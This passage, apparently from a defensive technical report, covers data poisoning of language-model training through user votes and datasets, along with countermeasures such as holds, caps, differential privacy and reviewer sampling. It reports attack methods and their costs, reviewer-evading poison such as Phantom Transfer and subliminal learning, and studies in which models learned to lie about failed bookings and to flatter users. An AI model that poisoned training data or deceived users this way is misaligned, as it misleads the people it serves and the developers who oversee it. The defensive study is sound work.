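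An attacker can still succeed by starting early enough. The gradual attacks on the backbone monitor took only weeks, but an attacker could run one for two years, after which all 24 models would be poisoned.

### Attacks that adapt or never stop

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, object that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons the data all at once, while a real attacker can watch how the model changes and adjust. This describes the set-up fairly, but it weakens the guarantee less than it suggests, because the earliness theorem already assumes that the attacker controls every vote from the affected models. Watching them would not give him any more votes.

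Bose and colleagues' own method has no time limit. They assume that each new item has a small, fixed chance of coming from an attacker who knows the model's full history and may choose the most harmful item allowed. They calculate an upper bound on the average long-run harm and use it to choose how strongly to restrain the model or how much random noise to add during training. So far they have done this only for estimating an average and for simple two-class classifiers. The bound also depends on the attacker's share of the data staying small, which a hold does not ensure.

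Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from successive rounds of data without keeping the old data. They prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of the rounds with data that pulls the model in his chosen direction, no method that limits how far each round can move the model can guarantee in every case that it will settle on the right answer. The poison is then statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change in the data.

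If an attacker poisons only a few rounds, the developer can look for unusually large changes in the model. But a large change may come either from poison in the latest round or from honest data correcting damage from an earlier one. Hu and Duan's method combines the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them, and raises an alarm if the result is far above its recent average. It then discards both rounds, without trying to work out which was bad, and returns to the model from before them.

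This works like a short hold on the model instead of the data, because each update stays provisional until the next one arrives. In tests on two image collections, the researchers poisoned 10 of 100 rounds, and the method detected every attack. On one collection, an undefended model's accuracy stayed fairly stable, so a developer who watched only accuracy could have missed the poisoning. These attacks were meant to make the model worse in general, though, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might not change the model enough to raise an alarm. The method also discards some legitimate data with each alarm.

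### What old data costs

Every week of delay also makes the training data a week older. Wang and Feizi's results give some idea of the harm this can do. They trained models on the latest month of headlines, then added progressively older ones.

| Category | Latest month | Latest 3 months | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.77% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
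| World news | 59.00% | 46.59% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 57.52% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 56.65% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 49.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Adding old data lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it cut accuracy on world news by more than half. The extra examples raised accuracy on travel and college headlines by 10 and 15 points.

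Some of the loss on world news may reflect changes in HuffPost's labels more than changes in the news. Most of HuffPost's categories appear in only some of the months, so the site may have renamed or reorganised its sections, leaving older headlines on the same subjects with different labels. This happens to operational data too, for example when a company changes its labelling rules.

The table measures the effect of adding old data, whereas a hold withholds the newest data. For a category like world news, a hold would probably do more harm than adding old data, since 12 months of headlines at least include the latest ones. For travel, a month's delay might make no noticeable difference if the developer has plenty of older examples.

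A developer can measure how much a two-week hold hurts performance by training one model on everything up to today and another on everything up to two weeks ago, then comparing them in each category on trusted data from the coming week. If the model trained without the latest two weeks of data recognises travel questions just as well but misses most of the new spam, the two kinds of data need holds of different lengths.

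Each extra week of holding data removes less poison than the week before. If people find half the remaining poison each week, the first week removes 50% of the original amount, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. The developer can measure the actual rate if staff record when each bad item arrived and when someone found it. Like the Wikipedia figures, these records leave out whatever nobody found, so they will make a hold look more effective than it is.

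Some systems cannot wait long. A two-week hold makes no sense for a product that retrains every five hours, as one coding assistant does, and a spam filter that ignored new campaigns for two weeks would miss most of them. In such cases, the developer can use data from trusted staff immediately and hold only data from outsiders. A shorter hold for established accounts would also help, but an attacker who hijacked one of those accounts would get the shorter hold too.

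## Votes on chatbot answers: limiting what one contributor can add

Holding data for a few weeks does little to expose dishonest votes on a chatbot's answers, but the developer can limit how many votes it accepts from each contributor.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) shows how one contributor might spread false claims through a chatbot without such a limit. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on the answers. After the model trained on those votes, it was more likely to repeat the attacker's false claims to other people.

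### Teaching a model a false fact by voting

Preference tuning trains a model to be more likely to give the kinds of answers people voted for. Voters can abuse it without writing the answers themselves, because they write the prompts. An attacker can write a prompt that leads the model to give a false statement on some tries and a true one on others, then upvote the false one. If the model already gave the false statement every time, upvoting it would change little.

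This kind of prompt can also work on newer models. In a poster about the same work, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that it produced the false statement 43% of the time with GPT-5 and 68% with Zephyr, the model they trained. At 43%, collecting 100 upvotes takes about 230 prompts. The GPT-5 figure shows only that the prompt works, since outsiders cannot train GPT-5 on the votes.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. One of the false facts was that a "wag" is an animal that lives in the jungle. They then recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true statement or a false one.

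Before training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that other people would ask. Random choice would give 50%, so the weaker version of the attack left the model close to guessing. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could write directly into the training data. The model's score on a short general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a holdout replay on that test would have missed the attack.

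The researchers also tried false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, because small models often get such questions wrong. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned votes, the rate rose to between 75% and 87%.

Adding 10,000 honest votes lowered it only to 73%. The number of poisoned votes that took is less clear, because the two versions of the paper differ. The 2026 revision gives one poisoned vote per 100 honest ones, which would be 100 votes, while the 2025 version gives 1,000.

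The honest votes were also easy to overcome because they concerned unrelated subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on. Real users who asked about the stock market might have voted down the false headlines.

#### Where the attack was weak

Most people ask a chatbot open questions rather than asking it to choose between two statements. On open questions about the invented facts, the model's answers hardly changed with up to 5,000 training examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers showed the attacker's influence. The poster gives 11% for invented facts and 8% for financial news, both with large amounts of training data.

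The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effects were only 11% and 5%. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* claims that the effects persist under both methods, but these DPO results are weak support for that.

The attack worked better on code. Poisoning 40% of 5,000 examples raised how often the model preferred code that skips a security check on web connections, from at most 3% of the time to 53%.

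Hilel and colleagues did not test any defence, and they acknowledge that commercial developers may already filter out votes like these. The claims about caps below are therefore arithmetic based on their results, and nobody has measured how well a cap stops this attack.

### What a cap costs the attacker

If an attack needs *N* poisoned items and a contribution cap allows *c* per account, the attacker needs *N* / *c* accounts, rounded up. The cap's value therefore depends on how much an account costs. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a year of prices for the text-message codes that platforms use to verify new accounts. Sellers charged an average of $0.26 per verification for a US number and $0.10 for a British one.

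The next table applies the US price to an attack that needs 100 votes. The last column assumes that the developer counts votes only from people with a $20 subscription and that the attacker pays for one month.

| Votes allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost with phone verification | Cost with a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | $0.26 | $20 |
| 50 | 2 | $0.52 | $40 |
| 20 | 5 | $1.30 | $100 |
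| 10 | 10 | $2.60 | $200 |
| 5 | 20 | $5.20 | $400 |
| 1 | 100 | $26 | $2,000 |

With phone verification alone, even a cap of one vote per account adds only about $26 to the cost of the attack. The real cost would be somewhat higher because some verification codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. At the 21% rate, an attacker who had to pay for failed codes would spend about $124 on 100 accounts.

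Prices also vary by country, and a Japanese phone number cost $4.93. A high price helps only if the developer can require a number from that country. On services such as Facebook, a person can register in one country and use the account in another, so attackers can buy wherever numbers are cheapest.

A cap is more effective against attacks that need more votes. The next table shows how many accounts the attacks on Zephyr would have needed under a cap of 10 votes per account.

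| Attack | Model's rate of false or insecure answers | Poisoned votes | Accounts needed | Phone verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, two choices | 65% | 200 | 20 | $5.20 |
| Financial news, two choices | 73% | 100 or 1,000 | 10 or 100 | $2.60 or $26 |
| Insecure code | 53% | 2,000 | 200 | $52 |
| Invented fact, open question | 16% | 5,000 | 500 | $130 |

These numbers hold only if an attack needs the same number of votes no matter how many honest votes there are. Souly and colleagues found that this was roughly true for poisoned documents, but the financial news results suggest that honest votes dilute poisoned ones a little. A company with millions of honest votes might therefore be harder to attack than the table implies.

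Besides paying for them, someone who runs 500 accounts has to keep them from looking alike, or the developer may link them by their voting patterns, as in the study of hijacked web mail accounts. Unlike trust weights, caps also limit hijacked accounts, because a long and honest record doesn't raise the number of votes an account may add.

The cap has to cover the same period as the training data. If each account may add 10 votes a month and the developer retrains on the past year's votes, an attacker can contribute 120 votes from one account, which is enough for the smaller attacks. Capping each account's votes across the whole training set avoids this.

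### Devices, payment methods and topics

Since accounts are easy to create, a developer may prefer to limit votes by something harder to obtain, such as a device or a payment card. A device cap limits the combined votes of all accounts on the same phone or computer. Attackers can get around it with more phones or with software that imitates them, and it also restricts people who share a machine in families, schools and libraries. A cap on each payment card is harder to avoid, but people who use a free service have no card on file, so the developer would have to ignore their votes or accept a weaker limit for them.

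Several caps can apply at once. Suppose an attacker runs 20 accounts on four devices and pays for the accounts with two cards, and the caps are five votes per account, 10 per device and 15 per card. The account cap alone would allow 100 votes, the device cap 40 and the card cap 30, so at most 30 get through.

Overlapping caps make it harder to decide which votes to keep, because a vote that fits within one cap may exceed another. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives an algorithm for a similar problem, in which each record belongs to several people. The algorithm keeps as many records as it can without letting any person exceed their limit, which can differ from person to person. A developer could apply it to votes by treating each vote's account, device and card as its owners.

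A topic cap limits the number of votes on one subject, regardless of who cast them. If a batch may include only 50 votes about wags, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can't add 100. But the attacker may still supply most of the 50. If 900 of the votes on a subject are poisoned and 100 are honest, a random choice of 50 will contain about 45 poisoned votes. The attacker can also try again in the next batch, or phrase the claim so that the software files it under other topics. Topic caps also discard many honest votes when a real news event leads many people to ask about the same thing.

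### Honest people who vote a lot

A cap on how much feedback one contributor can add restricts enthusiastic users as well as attackers. In most products a few people are likely to supply much of the feedback, so most of the data a cap removes will be theirs.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 honest contributors, 900 vote twice in a month, 90 vote 20 times and 10 vote 200 times, for a total of 5,600 votes. The ten heaviest users supply 36% of the votes.

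| Votes allowed per account | Honest votes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5,600 | 100% |
| 50 | 4,100 | 73% |
| 20 | 3,800 | 68% |
| 10 | 2,800 | 50% |
| 5 | 2,300 | 41% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 36% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 18% |

A cap of 10 votes per account has a false rejection rate of 50%, compared with 5.5% for the best filter for poisoned speech commands, and it adds only $2.34 to the cost of a 100-vote attack. With phone verification alone, that increase doesn't justify the lost data. If each account needs a $20 subscription, the same cap adds $180 to the attacker's cost for the same data loss.

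A cap may also remove unusually useful votes. If the ten heaviest users are translators, a cap of 10 removes 95% of their votes and perhaps most of the developer's information about the chatbot's translations. The developer can check by training one model with the cap and one without, then comparing them on each task. Without a cap, though, the model may mostly learn the tastes of ten people, so some developers would want one even if nobody were attacking.

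The developer could also keep every vote but reduce its weight. If a person casts *m* votes and *m* exceeds the cap *c*, each vote would count as *c*/*m*. With a cap of 10, a translator who casts 200 votes would contribute 200 examples at a weight of 0.05 each. This preserves the variety in the data while limiting the translator's total weight to 10. It is an open question whether 200 poisoned votes at that reduced weight do less harm than 10 at full weight.

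### Limiting influence instead of counting items

A cap counts all items equally, but some change a model much more than others. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the model. Researchers developed it so that nobody could work out from a trained model whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This requires the result of training to be nearly the same with or without that person's data.

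The version that protects everything a person contributed is called user-level differential privacy. Training has to include some randomness, so that each possible result has a probability. For any result, such as a model that believes in wags, the guarantee is:

P(result with the user's data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result without it) + *δ*

The developer chooses *ε*, and a smaller value gives a stricter limit. At *ε* = 0.1, one user can raise the probability of a result by up to about 11%, for example from 1% to 1.1%. The other term, *δ*, is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in a million.

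Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, describe how to train a language model this way. At each step, the program picks some users at random. For each one, it works out the average change to the model that a limited number of that user's examples call for. It shortens, or "clips", any change larger than a set size *C*, adds up the results and mixes in random noise:

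update = (sum of the clipped changes + noise) / expected number of users

If *C* is 1 and a poisoned account's data produces a change of size 40, the program reduces it to 1. Because of the averaging, someone with 500 votes has no more influence on a step than someone with five. The noise then hides most of any single user's remaining effect.

Many private training methods protect each example instead of each user. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that people who contribute more examples get less privacy under these methods. Heavy contributors can therefore also have more influence in a poisoning attack. With *ε* at 0.1 per example, the bound on how much someone with 100 examples can change the probability of a training outcome is a factor of *e*^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to be useful in practice.

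A contribution cap can turn a per-example privacy guarantee into a per-user one. Under general formulas, *ε* grew exponentially with the number of examples each user may add. Charles and colleagues proved a tighter result, and in the cases they plotted, *ε* grew almost in proportion to that number. The developer can therefore allow more examples per user for the same amount of noise.

### When users collude

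The guarantee for one user extends to a group. Replace the honest training set with the poisoned one by adding one attacker at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of a result by at most *e*^*ε*, so *k* colluding users can multiply it by at most:

*e*^(*kε*)

The next table uses an *ε* of 0.1 and leaves out *δ*, which would make little difference at these sizes. The last two columns show the highest probability that the guarantee allows for a result that would otherwise have had a 1% or 0.1% chance.

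| Colluding users | Largest increase | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 20 | 7.4 times | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 50 | 148 times | No limit | 15% |
| 100 | 22,026 times | No limit | No limit |

Ten users can't do much, but 50 could in principle make a 1% result certain. For a result with a starting probability *p*, the guarantee stops being useful once *k* reaches:

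ln(1/*p*) / *ε*

With *p* at 1% and *ε* at 0.1, that happens at 47 users. If a "user" is any account with a verified phone number, 47 of them cost about $12. Like a simple cap, the guarantee therefore depends on accounts being hard to get. It suits a setting such as a group of hospitals or paying companies much better than a public chatbot.

An *ε* of 0.1 is also strict. In a test on artificial data, Charles and colleagues used 1 as the default and tried values as high as 64. At an *ε* of 1, five users are enough to make the guarantee useless for a result with a 1% chance of occurring, and above 4.6 one user is enough.

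Frequent retraining weakens the limit further. If each new model starts from the last one and the same accounts contribute every time, the values of *ε* add up. For ten attackers who take part in 12 monthly runs, with *ε* = 0.1 per attacker per run, the limit is a factor of *e*^12, or about 160,000. Starting from the same clean model each time avoids this, because only the latest run then affects the result.

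#### Attacks on private training

Passing the point where the guarantee ends does not mean that an attack will work. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, compared the theory with attacks they had built. They measured an attack by its cost, meaning how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and proved that reducing the expected cost by a factor of *τ* takes at least this many poisoned items:

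*k* ≥ ln(*τ*) / *ε*

At an *ε* of 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven items and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. At an *ε* of 1, the minimums are one and three. These guarantees are per item, but the same formula gives the minimum number of users if the training protects users.

They then attacked small classifiers that used private training. With 317 artificial data points and *ε* at 0.1, changing 10 items had little effect, but the attacks improved steadily as the number of changed items rose from 20 to 100. With medical records of 310 patients and the same *ε*, they could push the model towards classifying a small group of abnormal spines as normal. With ratings of 1,598 red wines and *ε* at 1, changing 100 items moved the worst wine's predicted rating towards the top.

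The wine result is consistent with the theory, which gives no guarantee against 100 items at that setting. All the attacks did less damage than the theory allowed, though the gap narrowed as Ma and colleagues raised *ε* from 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest that the true limit may be tighter for particular training methods, or that better attacks may exist. Their attacker was also stronger than most, since he knew the whole training set and could change other people's items. Private training may therefore protect a model against more fake accounts than the formula guarantees, but a developer can't know how many more.

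### The accuracy lost to noise

Adding noise to hide an attacker's influence also makes it harder for the model to learn from honest users. Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that protecting all of a user's data takes significantly more noise than protecting single examples, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on news articles and on questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The privately trained models did better than the same model without fine-tuning. This shows that the private data was still worth using, but not that private training is better than ordinary fine-tuning with a simple cap, which a developer might use instead. The model was also very small by current standards.

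The contribution cap affects accuracy here too, because a high cap requires more noise and a low one throws away data. For the method that samples examples, Ganesh and Charles found that a cap at the median number of examples per user worked well. In the invented group of voters, that would be two votes each, which keeps 36% of the data. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a cap of one is often too strict, because a larger and more varied training set can make up for the extra noise. A developer who uses a cap without any noise can set it higher.

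Other work points to practical problems. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports that noise makes training less stable, based on a Google language model trained privately from scratch. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that private training of language models depends on very large batches, meaning many examples per training step. A small company with a few hundred voters may not have enough data for batches that large.

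Votes have been a harder case than text. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied a simple method that randomly reverses some votes before training. To protect a person who casts *m* votes, the method has to reverse each one with probability:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*ε*/*m*))

With *ε* at 1, the method reverses 27% of the votes from people who vote once, 47.5% from people who vote 10 times and 49.75% from people who vote 100 times. At 50%, the votes would contain no information. The upper limit that Zhang and colleagues derive for the method's error therefore rises as people contribute more, even though more data ought to help. Their own method leaves the votes unchanged and instead averages each user's effect on training, removes outliers and then adds noise. It beat other user-level methods at writing text with a chosen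 sentiment and at summarising.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when training the reward model, which learns to predict people's votes. The chatbot then learns from that model. They prove that privacy still adds error beyond the ordinary error from limited data. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, their approach did better than earlier private methods.

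Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also leaves a gap for poisoning because it protects only the votes. They treat the prompts and answers as public, assuming that these come from an existing dataset. In the attack on Zephyr, the attacker also wrote the prompts, which put the false statements into the training data. A guarantee against that attack has to cover everything the account contributed.

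## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: human review of feedback

Caps and private training limit what one account can do, but they don't correct a bias that many honest users share. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI had started using its users' votes in a new way and believes those votes helped to cause the problem, though nobody had attacked the system.

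### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

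The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed the chatbot's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on votes:

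total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × vote score

| Weight on votes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The frank answer stays ahead after an increase from 10% to 20%, so a test of that change alone would show no problem. At 30%, flattery becomes the better strategy, even though the users vote exactly as before.

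### What the checks showed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model, but the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The test therefore shared the bias in the model's training, which made the model more likely to do well. Meta's engineers had a similar problem when they tested models on data that probably contained the same bugs as the training data.

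The last check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Four employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times, also published by Khaleej Times).

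Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, says the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI does not say who made it. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, and HH did well on both.

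### The rollback and what followed

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached a great many people in those few days.

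OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. A developer that lets behaviour problems block a release should also require anyone who overrules a reviewer to record the reason.

OpenAI did not promise in either report to stop training on votes. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That may help with advice that people later regret, but some people stay satisfied with an agreeable chatbot. Shortly before OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them objected to its retirement, in part because they found the newer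 model cold. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before, so they were attached to GPT-4o in general.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that later work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. Collecting such cases is a good way to build a replay set, but it does not show how much weight OpenAI now gives users' votes.

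### Letting a judge veto users' votes

A developer could keep the votes and have someone else reject the bad ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on ratings from language models playing the users.

In one setting, a travel assistant's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people asked a therapy chatbot to approve of harmful habits. The model learned to give this approval even when only 2% of these users rewarded it. It identified those users from cues in their background information and treated everyone else properly, so an average over all users would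 hardly show the change.

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a written set of principles to judge by;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations kept as examples of what not to do.

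Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge often missed this, and a user might mistake it for helpful advice.

Vetoes did not always prevent harm that the judge could recognise. In the therapy setting and another about politics, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Each round of training rewards responses that please users and pass the judge, so a judge that works well in the first round may work less well in later ones.

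The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on sycophancy benchmarks. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. The users were simulated and the model was small, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce such behaviour in a real product. It does suggest that OpenAI's new sycophancy tests need to include conversations with users who reward flattery.

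### How much a random sample can find

Human reviewers can also read the data before training, but usually only a sample. If a share *p* of a large batch is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one poisoned item is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Poisoning rate | 100 items read | 500 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 95% | Over 99% |
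| 0.025% | 2% | 12% | 53% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 70% |

A rate of 0.025% means 250 poisoned items in a batch of a million. At one minute per item, reading 12,000 items from the batch takes 200 hours. A large company could do this for an occasional release, but not for a model that retrains every day.

Reviewers also have to recognise the poisoned items. If they recognise a fraction *q* of the poisoned items they read, *pq* replaces *p* in the formula. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 then gives a 78% chance of detection if they recognise half of the poisoned items, and 14% if they recognise one in 20.

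A clean sample doesn't establish that a batch is safe. If perfect reviewers find no poison in 3,000 items, the developer can be about 95% confident that the poisoning rate is below 0.1%. A batch of a million could still contain almost 1,000 poisoned items, and the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed only 250.

Reading a sample removes very little poison directly. If 1,000 of a million items are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of them. As with spot checks during a hold, most of the benefit comes from following up on the accounts that sent the poisoned items.

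### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can find more bad data by reading the items most likely to be bad. Suppose a rule picks out 10,000 suspicious items from that batch of a million, perhaps because they come from new accounts that vote alike, and 500 of the 1,000 poisoned items are among them. The poisoning rate in this group is 5%, so reading 60 of its items gives a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item, whereas a random sample of the whole batch would need 3,000 items for the same chance.

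The advantage disappears if the rule is wrong. When the suspicious group is no worse than the rest, reviewing 60 items gives only a 6% chance of finding poison, and an attacker who knows the rule can keep poisoned items out of that group. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample. If they find poison there that the rule missed, they can use it to improve the rule.

Neither type of sample would have worked well on the GPT-4o votes if reviewers had judged them one at a time, because a thumbs-up on a kind answer is not an error. The bias appears only when reviewers compare many votes, for example by labelling answers as frank or flattering and checking which group gets more approval. If the true approval rates are 50% and 55%, they need about 1,600 answers in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

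That comparison requires somebody to suspect flattery first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, built a tool that looks for such patterns without being told what to expect. It works on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and uses features, which are signals inside a language model that respond to particular concepts. For each pair, it measures how much more strongly a concept appears in the preferred answer. It then compares one group of similar examples with all the others:

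difference = average shift inside the group − average shift outside it

Subtracting the outside average removes patterns common to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. A large difference suggests that training will make the model show that concept more often in that kind of conversation. Another model describes the group, and a person can then read examples from it.

The researchers applied the tool to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and then trained a model on it to check the tool's predictions. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how the model changed (an *R*² of 0.9) for concepts across the whole dataset, and 58% for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt. The tool correctly predicted that the model would become more sycophantic about speculative physics. It also found examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and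 the trained model scored worse on safety.

Many of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. A reviewer who read 500 random examples would have a 39% chance of seeing even one from a given group, and one example would probably not reveal a pattern. The tool directs the reviewer to the whole group. It should work better for honest but biased votes than for deliberate poison, because an attacker could spread the poison across many subjects.

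### Poison that reviewers do not recognise

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an AI judge and three anomaly detectors on 5,040 honest maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject and contained nothing harmful, so a reviewer might not recognise one.

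AI judges did no better in *Phantom Transfer*, which tested poisoned data that gives a model a hidden liking for something, such as a country. Even the judge that Draganov and colleagues had briefed on the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned items, and the filters flagged about as much of the clean data. The judges did catch every example of a cruder backdoor. The poisoned text looked harmless to the researchers too, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

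This attack may be harder to carry out through user feedback than those results suggest. Its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, which was what mattered for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. If this also holds when the poisoned share is low, a large amount of honest data would weaken the attack, and a contribution cap would help.

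Reading more of the data helped when the poisoned examples were visible but rare. Egler and colleagues gave an AI auditor a tool for viewing training examples one at a time. With only that tool, it caught 23.1% of the harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. It had particular trouble with a dataset in which 1% of the examples were bad. The audits lasted around 20 steps, and 20 random examples from such a dataset have only an 18% chance of including a bad one. The auditor succeeded after other models had summarised every example for it.

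Repeating the review also helped. When the researchers allowed no false positives, a single audit with access to the data and both the original and fine-tuned models caught 5.6% of harmful cases. An auditor that first read the reports of ten separate audits caught 49.4%.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Sometimes there is nothing in the text for a reviewer to recognise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

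1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" much more often than before. A reviewer could read all 10,000 examples and see only numbers.

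The effect is fragile. It appears most consistently when the teacher and the student come from the same original model, and it almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, they found it when they used LoRA but not when they updated all the weights. Updating all the weights also greatly weakened the attack in *PoisonForge*.

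The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. In one test, an untrained Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student named it 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time when tested without it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on that fragility. Hu and colleagues produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, either by adding tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. The second method does not use LoRA, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably too strong.

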